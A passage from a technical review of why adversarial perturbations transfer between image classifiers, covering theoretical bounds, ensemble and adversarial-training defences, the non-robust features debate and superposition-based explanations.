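(ξₛ + ξₜ) / (Jₘᵢₙ − εB(1 + √((1 + Sₘₐₓ)/2)) − βε²),

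provided the denominator is positive.

The proof uses the limit that applies to an attacker using two models at once. For at least one of the models, the step moves at most ε√((1 + Sₘₐₓ)/2) along the gradient. This limits how much that model's loss on the true label can rise and how much its loss on a wrong label can fall, so the model can be fooled only if its loss on the true label was already high. The share of images with a loss above some level is at most the average loss divided by that level.

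The table gives the bound when the average losses add up to 0.1, Jₘᵢₙ is 5, B is 2 and β is 0.2.

| Budget | Bound, perpendicular gradients | Bound, identical gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| 1.2 | 16.3% | none |
| 1.5 | none | none |

At small budgets, the cosine between the models' gradients hardly affects the bound. Two identical models have the same low bound as two with perpendicular gradients, because the attack can barely fool either model. The cosine makes a large difference only in a narrow range of budgets, just below the point where the theorem stops giving a bound. Smoother models with shorter gradients have lower bounds at every cosine, so the theorem supports regularising models this way, but mainly because it makes each model harder to attack.

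*TRS* also proves a bound that does not involve gradients. It applies to tasks with two labels and attacks that barely change the distribution of inputs. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the distributions of original and attacked inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If both models have error rates of at most e, and the attack fails on the source with probability at most α, it fails on the target with probability at most α + 2e + ρ. For example, if e is 2%, α is 10% and ρ is 5%, the attack fails on the target at most 19% of the time.

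The difficulty is that ρ is close to 1. Natural images almost never contain the faint pattern that an attack adds, so the distributions of natural and attacked images barely overlap. To keep ρ small and still fool an accurate model, an attack would have to make changes such as turning a handwritten 3 into something that passes for an ordinary 7.

### Ensembles trained for both properties

The paper with the two theorems also reports experiments on ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks, trained with two penalties for each pair of networks in addition to the usual loss. The first penalty was the absolute value of the cosine between the two networks' gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. Adam and colleagues had recommended opposed gradients, but the researchers avoided these because they expected them to give the models contradictory behaviour. The second penalty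 was on the length of both gradients at the worst point in a small region around each training image. A six-step inner search found that point, and the region grew during training.

The second penalty is meant to make the networks smooth, but it limits the length of the gradient, not how fast the gradient changes. A steep linear model has a β of zero and would still receive a large penalty. *TRS* cites a theorem that links gradient length to smoothness for common networks, but a short gradient also protects a network directly, because each step raises its loss by less.

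The next table gives the share of attacked test images that each ensemble classified correctly when the attacker had full access to it. The budgets are l∞ changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the iterative attacks took 50 steps. GAL is Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss. DVERGE trains each member on images that carry another member's non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

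| Training of the ensemble | MNIST, iterative, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, iterative, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, one step, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| DVERGE | 28.8% | 10.5% | 53.4% |
| Cosine penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Gradient-length penalty only | 80.7% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Both penalties | 85.1% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

The cosine penalty alone gave no protection against iterative attacks. Even to first order, an attacker needs a budget only 1.7 times as large to attack three networks at once as to attack one, if the three gradients are perpendicular and of equal length.

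The gradient-length penalty accounted for most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Adding the cosine penalty raised accuracy against the iterative attack by about 4 percentage points on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. It helped more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small changes that cause an error, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58%. The two penalties therefore seem to complement each other, but how much depends on the attack.

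The result for strong attacks is fairly reliable, because increasing the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of the ensemble with both penalties only from 85.1% to 83.5% on MNIST.

They also tested attackers who had only ordinary ensembles as sources. Each attacker had 18 attempts per image and succeeded if any of them worked. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.04, the ensemble trained with both penalties was still 55% accurate, compared with 28% for DVERGE, 22% for GAL and 0% for an ordinary ensemble. However, the penalties lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 86.7%, and each pass through the training data took 1,292 seconds, compared with 139 for GAL. An attacker who trained an ensemble with the same two penalties would be a harder test.

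With a perturbation budget of 0.02, GAL was 59% accurate against attacks transferred from ordinary models, but under 1% accurate against an iterative attack that used the ensemble's own gradients. Low cosine similarity thus protected it against transferred attacks, but hardly at all against an attacker with full access.

Adversarial training gave far more protection on CIFAR-10 than either penalty. Against the iterative attack with a budget of 0.02, an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks was 76.1% accurate on the images it had classified correctly before the attack. The ensemble with both penalties was about 17% accurate by the same measure, or 15.1% on all images. Adding the two penalties to adversarial training raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.6%.

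On MNIST, the combination helped much more at large budgets. The researchers had adversarially trained the networks with a budget of 0.2. Under transferred attacks with a budget of 0.4, accuracy was 8.1% with adversarial training alone and 98.5% with the penalties added. The penalties may have kept the loss flat over a wider region than adversarial training covered.

### Why slightly robust sources transfer better

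Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, looked for the training methods that produce the best source model for transfer attacks. They started from the observation that a network adversarially trained with a very small perturbation budget is often a better source than an ordinary one, while a network trained with a large budget is worse.

Their lower bound has the same form as the one in *TRS*, but they replace β with a local measure. They use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. Its average over images is a smoothness score that they can estimate from a sample. A smoother source raises cₛ, which raises the bound. A higher cosine, a more accurate source and a more effective attack also raise the bound.

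Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using various adversarial budgets with three random seeds each. As the budget rose from zero, the networks quickly became smoother, then improved only slightly. The cosine similarity between their gradients and those of ordinary target networks fell gradually throughout. Transfer rose while smoothness was improving quickly, then fell as similarity kept declining and smoothness barely improved.

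They explain the gain in smoothness by splitting the adversarial loss into the ordinary loss and the largest increase that a perturbation of length ε can cause. If an image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and this increase is about σε²/2, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature in proportion to the square of the budget ε. In practice, images are rarely at an exact minimum, so adversarial training with a small budget probably shrinks the gradient first.

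They attribute the loss of similarity to the training data. Adversarial images lie slightly off the set of natural images, so a network trained on them learns from a different distribution than the ordinary target, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks align with one another better than ordinary networks do, since their training data share the same kind of shift.

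To test the idea, they tried other changes to the training data. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and label smoothing lowers the certainty of each label slightly below 100%. They also tried penalising the input gradient or the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of every output, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Somepalli and colleagues had used. The table gives the mean success rate over four target networks for iterative attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

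| How the source was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81% | 27% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| Mixup, mild | 60% | 17% |
| Label smoothing, mild | 50% | 11% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95% | 68% |
| SAM | 97% | 52% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 98% | 77% |

Label smoothing made the networks smoother on both datasets but reduced their gradient similarity and transfer. Mixup also reduced both. The data changes that produced the most accurate networks on ordinary images produced some of the worst sources, which contradicts an earlier claim that sources that generalise better also transfer better.

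Input-gradient and Jacobian penalties improved smoothness most, while SAM did better on similarity. This trade-off fits the results on the two datasets, where SAM was better than the input-gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNette. The ImageNette gap is less certain because the input-gradient penalty's results there varied by up to about 16 percentage points between runs. Combining SAM with a Jacobian penalty gave the best or nearly the best source on both datasets.

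The attack's budget also affects the balance between gradient similarity and smoothness. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3% but raised it against VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3%. In the second-order estimate, the similarity term grows in proportion to the budget and the curvature term grows with its square, so similarity should matter relatively more for small perturbations.

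Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised sources transferred better for every learning algorithm they tested. Zhang and colleagues consider this only partly right, because adversarial training with a large budget makes a network smoother but a worse source. The two results can be reconciled by considering gradient similarity. In Demontis and colleagues' linear SVMs, stronger regularisation also aligned the gradients more closely, so smoothness and similarity improved together, whereas adversarial training increases smoothness but reduces similarity.

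The theorem has the same form as the bound in *TRS*, so it also guarantees nothing for a model and its exact copy. It suggests which quantities to measure, but the evidence for the trade-off comes from the experiments. Adversarial training changes both quantities at once, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributes to transfer.

### Matching a source to another model

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a source network trained on ImageNet to match the output probabilities of a second, independently trained network, the witness. This one change should affect both similarity and smoothness. The fine-tuning took one pass through the same training data and minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Perturbations made on the fine-tuned source transferred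 better across a wide range of attacks and target networks.

The researchers expected the fine-tuning to steer the source towards features that different networks share. The perturbations made on the fine-tuned source contained more low-frequency patterns (broad variations in brightness or colour), which they associate with features people can recognise. Training on output probabilities, which are softer than a single correct label, also tends to make a network smoother.

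Ma and colleagues measured the average length of the input gradient on 1,000 photographs, before and after an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

| Network | Gradient length, photograph | Gradient length, after attack | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 0.056 | 0.453 | 8.1 times |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 0.032 | 0.171 | 5.3 times |
| ViT-B/16, original | 0.060 | 0.184 | 3.1 times |
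| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 0.029 | 0.055 | 1.9 times |

A shorter gradient alone is weak evidence of smoothness, because a less confident network can also have a shorter gradient. The growth column is more informative, since rescaling the loss does not change it. The gradient still grew along the attack, but by about a third less than before, so the fine-tuning probably made the loss less curved. The gradient was also shorter on photographs with random noise added, which suggests that the effect is not limited to adversarial examples.

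The experiment cannot separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of similarity. A control could fine-tune a network on softened versions of its own outputs, which would smooth it without using a second network. Comparing this control with the witness method would show how much the witness contributes.

### Does a flat loss region guarantee transfer?

Ma and colleagues also plotted the loss around a photograph whose original perturbation did not transfer. That perturbation was at a sharp peak of the source's loss, where a small move in any direction greatly reduced the loss. The perturbation from the fine-tuned source was in a broad, flat area and fooled the target. Other researchers had already reported that adversarial examples from flat regions transfer better.

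A plausible reason is that small differences between models matter less in a flat region. If the target model has the same high-loss region, slightly shifted or stretched, a point in the middle of a broad region is still inside it, while a point on a narrow peak may fall outside.

Finding a flat region of high loss on the source model can help an attack transfer only if the target also has high loss in a similar region. Flatness does not make the attack point in a direction that both models share. Two linear models with perpendicular weights, for example, are perfectly smooth, but a step along one model's gradient does not change the other's score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing produced smoother networks, but attacks transferred from them much worse.

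### The bounds at real budgets

Ma and colleagues' measurements allow a test of the second-order estimate on real networks, with each network treated as the target. For the original ResNet-50, the length of the gradient grew by 0.397, from 0.056 to 0.453, within a step of length at most ε. Its β must therefore be at least 0.397/ε, so the curvature term βε²/2 is at least 0.199ε. The first-order term is 0.056ε times the cosine. Even with a cosine of 1, the curvature term is more than three times the first-order term, so curvature could cancel the first-order rise.

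| Network | Cosine needed for any guaranteed rise |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 3.5 (impossible) |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 2.2 (impossible) |
| ViT-B/16, original | 1.03 (impossible) |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 0.45 |

These are minimum requirements, because the true β could be much larger than the growth in average gradient length suggests. Separately trained ImageNet networks typically have gradient cosines of around 0.02, so the second-order estimate does not guarantee transfer between them at this budget, even though attacks of this size often transfer. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which curvature always works against the attacker, but in these networks the gradient grows along the attack, which helps the attacker.

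The upper bound also fails at this budget. A change of 4/255 to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image has an l2 length of about 6.1. For the original ResNet-50, B is at least 0.453, so εB is at least 2.8. With perpendicular gradients, the bound then requires Jₘᵢₙ to be above 4.7, which means that the network must never give a wrong label a probability above 0.9%. ImageNet networks regularly misclassify ordinary photographs with much higher confidence.

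ReLU networks raise a more basic problem. Their gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one linear piece to the next, so no finite β exists and the theorems do not strictly apply to the ResNet-20 ensembles they inspired. The Hessian is finite inside each piece but does not capture the jumps. The network's scores are exactly linear there, so the only curvature comes from the loss function. Zhang and colleagues also measure the Hessian only at natural images, whereas the guarantee depends on curvature along the whole path from the image to its perturbed version, where the loss could bend sharply even if it is nearly flat at every natural image.

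A version of the estimate does hold for ReLU networks. If D is the largest change in the target's gradient along the step, the loss rises by at least ε(cos(g, h)‖h‖₂ − D). An attacker with access to both models could estimate D by sampling points along the step. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient along the line to an adversarial image differed from the original gradient by over 250% on average. If D is 2.5‖h‖₂, the bound is negative even when the cosine is 1, so it doesn't guarantee any increase in loss.

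The other constants are just as hard to estimate. Sₘᵢₙ, Sₘₐₓ and B are extremes over all possible inputs, and a sample can show only that the true extreme is at least as extreme as the one found. A single image with exactly opposed gradients sets Sₘᵢₙ to −1, even if every other image has a cosine of 0.9. *TRS* and Zhang and colleagues use averages and penalties in their experiments, so their results can agree with the direction of the theorems but cannot confirm the numerical values of the bounds. A bound that used the average cosine and the actual change in gradient along the attack would be easier to check, but it would need the target's gradients, which a real attacker does not have.

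## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images: shared features or coincidence

Gradient alignment helps a perturbation transfer, but it does not explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. One possibility is that the networks learn the same predictive patterns from the data, so a perturbation that adds one of these patterns affects them all. Another is that the alignment comes from the networks' architecture, the training algorithm or the high dimension of the input, and is unrelated to the patterns that predict labels in real images. In 2019, researchers tested this by training new networks on adversarial images with wrong labels and checking whether the networks could classify ordinary photographs.

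### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. If the labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when y f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the perturbation budget, to make y f(x) as small as possible. A useful non-robust feature is one whose average is positive on the original images but not after the attack.

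Their theoretical model has two classes of normally distributed inputs, centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates of x are uncorrelated, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.125 units from the centre of each class. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would be 84% accurate, and its boundary would be 1 unit from each centre.

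The second input here predicts the label, unlike the second coordinate in the boundary-tilting example, so any model that fits the data well must tilt its decision boundary the same way. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to this kind of shared tilt. Models trained on separate samples of the same data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all.

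### Training on wrong labels

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. They then chose a class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until the classifier gave it that class, and changed the label to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

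In one version, each image's new class was random. In the other, it depended on the true class, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat".

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

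Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbation links the dog photographs to the label "cat", so it must contain something that real cats also have. If it had exploited only a quirk of the first classifier, the new network would have learned a pattern that real cats lack and failed on ordinary photographs.

The result for random classes is weaker evidence because a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the attack. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 in images labelled "cat" and −0.1 in images labelled "dog", so a network could learn the robust feature from this small difference. In *Robust Feature Leakage*,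 Goh (2019) estimated that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled data.

The fixed relabelling removes this problem. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature averages −0.9 for images labelled "cat" and 0.9 for images labelled "dog". A network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary photographs. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from features that the small perturbation reversed, and the new network learned them even though the robust features also predicted its training labels.

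Another objection is that the new network copies the first one, because the perturbations encode what the first network learned. Eric Wallace raised a version of this by training networks on other kinds of mislabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiments also work when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the weights. It could be copying the features, but that is their claim, and copied features would raise accuracy on real photographs only if they were useful there.

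To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarial images made with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule. The higher an architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images after this training, the more often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. One would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same features. But five architectures are a small sample, and resemblance to the ResNet-50 in some other respect could raise both the accuracy and the transfer rate.

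### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He trained one ResNet-18 as the source and ten more from different random weights. His attack changed an image so that the source predicted a chosen wrong class while the other ten networks stayed correct. At each step it minimised the source's loss on the wrong class plus the ten networks' average loss on the true class. He then tested the images on another ResNet-18 that the attack had not used.

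He also repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with a fixed rule that moved every label to the next class in the list. The last two columns of the table show how often the resulting network predicted the true class of unaltered test images and how often it predicted the next class instead.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Source gives the chosen class | New network gives the chosen class | After mislabelled training: true class | After mislabelled training: next class |
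|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the source network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Those networks learned the visible content of the images instead, so they gave unmodified images of dogs the wrong label that dogs had in the training set. Their accuracy on the true classes was therefore well below the 10% expected from guessing.

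This result refutes the claim that all adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns in the data. Engstrom and colleagues say they never intended that claim, and the original paper allows for other causes in a footnote. Their main conclusion still holds, because ordinary attacks do find useful features. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that stopped transferring were the ones a network could no longer learn from.

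The support is limited because the attack avoids any direction that affects ten other ResNet-18s, whether the direction comes from the data or from their shared architecture. The experiment therefore shows that the learnable signal is in the part of the perturbation that networks share, but not that this part contains only that signal. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar split in the gradients of ImageNet networks.

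The two groups' results also differ on which features networks rely on more. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on the fixed-relabelled data follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's replication found the same for the l2 attack (33.2% against 27.3%) but the opposite for the l∞ attack (23.7% against 40.4%). The balance seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

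Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. The scores of models A and B in the boundary-tilting example, x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂, are such a pair. Model B's score is a useful non-robust feature under the definition, although its fragile part, 10x₂, predicts nothing.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition is too broad but argue that their experiment excludes such cases. An attack on model B would change x₂ and leave x₁ almost unchanged. A network trained on the relabelled images would then associate x₁ with the wrong class and fail on real data, but the networks in the experiment succeeded.

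Nakkiran used images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong, to show that adversarial examples can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist any change below 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Its predictions then changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels. Nakkiran did not test whether these perturbations transferred between networks.

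Later work still distinguishes perturbations that add or remove features of the data from those that exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into artefacts of the dataset and small patterns entangled with robust features, and uses the entanglement to motivate targeted attacks that transfer well. It is less surprising that different networks learn these small patterns if the patterns are usually part of something a person would recognise.

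### Whether the second network makes the same mistake

If a perturbation works by adding features of cats, a second network that uses those features should also classify the image as a cat. If it works because the image has moved a long way in a direction that raises every network's loss, the second network may assign any wrong label. The wrong label that the second network assigns is therefore evidence about why the perturbation transfers.

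Agreement in untargeted attacks is hard to interpret because it can arise from classes that look alike, such as handwritten 4s and 9s. Targeted attacks are a better test because the attacker chooses the class in advance. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary perturbations made a new ResNet-18 predict the chosen class 52.1% or 82.5% of the time, depending on the budget. Picking evenly among the wrong classes would give at most 11%, so this is strong evidence that the perturbations contained patterns specific to the chosen class.

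The agreement almost disappears between different architectures on ImageNet photographs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked a ResNet-50 with an l∞ budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin transformer. An ordinary untargeted attack fooled these three networks 6.2% of the time on average, and the strongest specialised attack, OPS, fooled them 11.7% of the time. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen class 99.4% of the time on the ResNet-50 but never on the other three networks, each tested on 500 images.

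Failure to reproduce the chosen class does not rule out shared features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network can respond to the added pattern and still place the image in a neighbouring class. Two networks may also weight the same pattern differently. But the results suggest that the networks in the mislabelled-data experiments were unusually favourable cases, since they had few classes and, in Nakkiran's tests, shared an architecture.

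### Features that other training objectives do not use

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They used another kind of dataset from the 2019 work, in which each image is made by changing an unrelated image until a trained network's internal activations match those for a chosen photograph. An image made with an ordinary network mostly contains the non-robust features that network uses, while one made with an adversarially trained network mostly contains robust features.

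They trained networks on these images with four objectives: supervised learning; contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its activations, and divided the accuracy by that of a network trained on natural images with the same objective. The table gives some of the resulting ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

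| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Non-robust features | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Non-robust features kept much of their usefulness under supervised learning but lost most of it under the other objectives. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, but the lowest ratio across the four objectives was still 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training objective. Features extracted from the self-supervised networks were also of little use under other objectives, so the result does not depend on extracting the features from a supervised model.

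Transfer also depended much more on the training objective than on the architecture. With an l∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, perturbations transferred well among a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning.

This is a problem for any explanation of transfer based only on the data, because all the networks learned from the same images. It is equally a problem for explanations based on architecture or input dimension, which were also the same in the contrastive comparison. The results fit an account in which the data contain many predictive patterns and the training objective determines which ones a network uses. The XOR digits are a simpler case, because the linear model cannot use the product of the two centre pixels.

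Whether such patterns are "real" features is partly a matter of definition. Li and colleagues count a feature as real only if it is useful under every objective, but a pattern that predicts labels only for supervised networks can still make perturbations transfer between them. Their second finding more directly challenges the 2019 claim by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a robust network. Under AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks, one such network was only 12% accurate at an l∞ budget of 4/255. Removing fragile features from the data is therefore not enough to remove the vulnerability.

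### Similarity among robust networks

In the two-input model, Ilyas and colleagues can calculate what adversarial training does to the features a classifier uses. The classifier behaves as if the covariance matrix were

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ at 10, the weights change from 1 and 40 to about 0.84 and 0.85. The boundary moves from 0.125 to 0.77 units from the class centres, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%. Adversarial training shifts the weight away from the fragile input.

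If real images contain many more fragile patterns than any one network needs, ordinary networks could each rely on different ones. Adversarial training would leave fewer patterns to choose from, so robust networks should resemble one another more. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022) reported that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet used similar input features and had similar internal activations whatever their architecture, while ordinary networks did not. On CIFAR-10, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs ignored largely the same changes to the input.

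Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with more datasets and four measures of similarity. On ImageNet, the activations of robust networks were more alike by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure rose significantly with robustness. The share of ordinary images on which two networks made the same prediction fell as robustness increased.

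Another of their tests is closer to a transfer attack. They changed an image of one class until network A's activations matched those for an image of another class, then showed the result to network B. If A is an ordinary network, the changed image looks almost the same as the original, like an adversarial example. Agreement between A and B on such images rose with robustness on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Robust networks therefore respond to more of the same changes in the input, even where their activations on ordinary photographs are no more alike.

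Klabunde and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement to the last layer, which turns activations into class scores. When they retrained only that layer, the networks' predictions became more similar. So two robust networks could react the same way to a perturbation and still give different wrong labels.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reported in July 2026 that gradient signs were similar among adversarially trained classifiers but not among ordinary ones. The researchers marked each pixel value as +1, −1 or 0 according to the sign of the gradient there, with 0 for gradients too small to matter, and computed the cosine between two networks' maps. The robust networks' maps were concentrated on the objects in the photographs. Concentration on the same regions would not by itself give a positive cosine, because unrelated signs would cancel. The networks' gradients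 must also have matched in whether they pointed towards a brighter or darker pixel.

Transfer between these networks followed the similarity, but the rates were too low to help an attacker much. With an l∞ budget of 4/255, perturbations made on one robust network fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks. The contrast is clearer when the transfer rate is divided by the target's white-box success rate, which shows how much of their vulnerability two networks share. White-box attacks succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images for the robust networks, so transferred attacks achieved between a tenth and a third of the white-box rate. For the ordinary networks, which white-box attacks fool almost every time, the share was about 3%.

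Sharing an architecture was not enough for perturbations to transfer between models. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time. The researchers also tested a system that answers questions about pictures, using the ordinary CLIP image encoder and three robust encoders with the same architecture. CLIP's perturbations changed the system's answers at most 0.6% of the time when it used a robust encoder, while one robust encoder's perturbations were up to 91% as effective on another as a white-box attack.

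Similarity at the original image does not fully predict transfer. The maps of ordinary and robust classifiers had almost nothing in common. Yet with a budget of 16/255, perturbations from a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for those from an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that such a large budget may damage the image's content enough to confuse any network. Another possibility is that robust features, like those that mildly robust sources retain, are also useful to ordinary networks, although they make up only a small part of an ordinary network's gradient.

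### Features packed into too few dimensions

Superposition offers an explanation based on how a network represents features. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then produces a small false reading in the features it overlaps with. The network can suppress this interference by filtering out weak readings, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

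An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing the target feature directly raises its reading by 0.1, and changing the 50 others raises it by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same argument as for linear models, with features in place of pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that in small artificial networks, vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and reconstructed them. They varied the amount of superposition across 30 networks by changing how often each feature was present, and the networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack.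 Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time, on ordinary and robust ResNet-18s. The autoencoders approximated the robust networks' activations more accurately, as one would expect if robust networks pack in fewer features. This evidence is indirect, because something else about robust networks might make their activations easier to approximate, though Gorton and Lewis could not think what. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the same mechanism with toy models and public datasets.

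Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain transfer, among other facts. *Toy Models of Superposition* is more cautious and suggests only that superposition "could arguably predict" it. The prediction assumes that the same features overlap in both networks, because an attack that relies on interference in one would otherwise fail on the other. In the toy networks, all 100 features are equally important, so nothing obvious determines which ones overlap. Two networks could have the same pattern of overlaps with different features in each position. In real networks, the statistics of the data might favour particular overlaps, for instance between features that rarely occur together.

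### Observations that separate the explanations

The mislabelled-data experiment is the clearest evidence against a purely geometric cause of transfer. If networks shared directions only because of their architecture or the input dimension, perturbations along those directions could still transfer, but a network trained on them would not learn to recognise real cats.

The experiment does not easily separate shared features from superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on the perturbations works because they contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. If the overlaps were unique to the first network, the new one would learn to associate "cat" with unrelated features that real cats lack, and its accuracy would stay near chance. Superposition can therefore explain the 43.7% accuracy only if networks share their overlaps or if the perturbations also contain some genuine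 features of the chosen class. If networks share their overlaps, then among networks that recognise the same features equally well, transfer should be strongest between those whose features overlap in the same way. Toy models are the natural place to test this, because researchers know every feature and can fix the overlaps in advance.

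## Attacks on inputs transfer while attacks on internal representations often do not

Two networks can learn the same features and still store them differently, because training does not fix which hidden units carry which feature. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of transfer based on this. Image classifiers all receive pixels and language models all receive text, but each network has its own internal coordinates. The paper therefore predicts that input perturbations will transfer between models, and that perturbations of internal activations will fail to transfer unless the models' activations are aligned.

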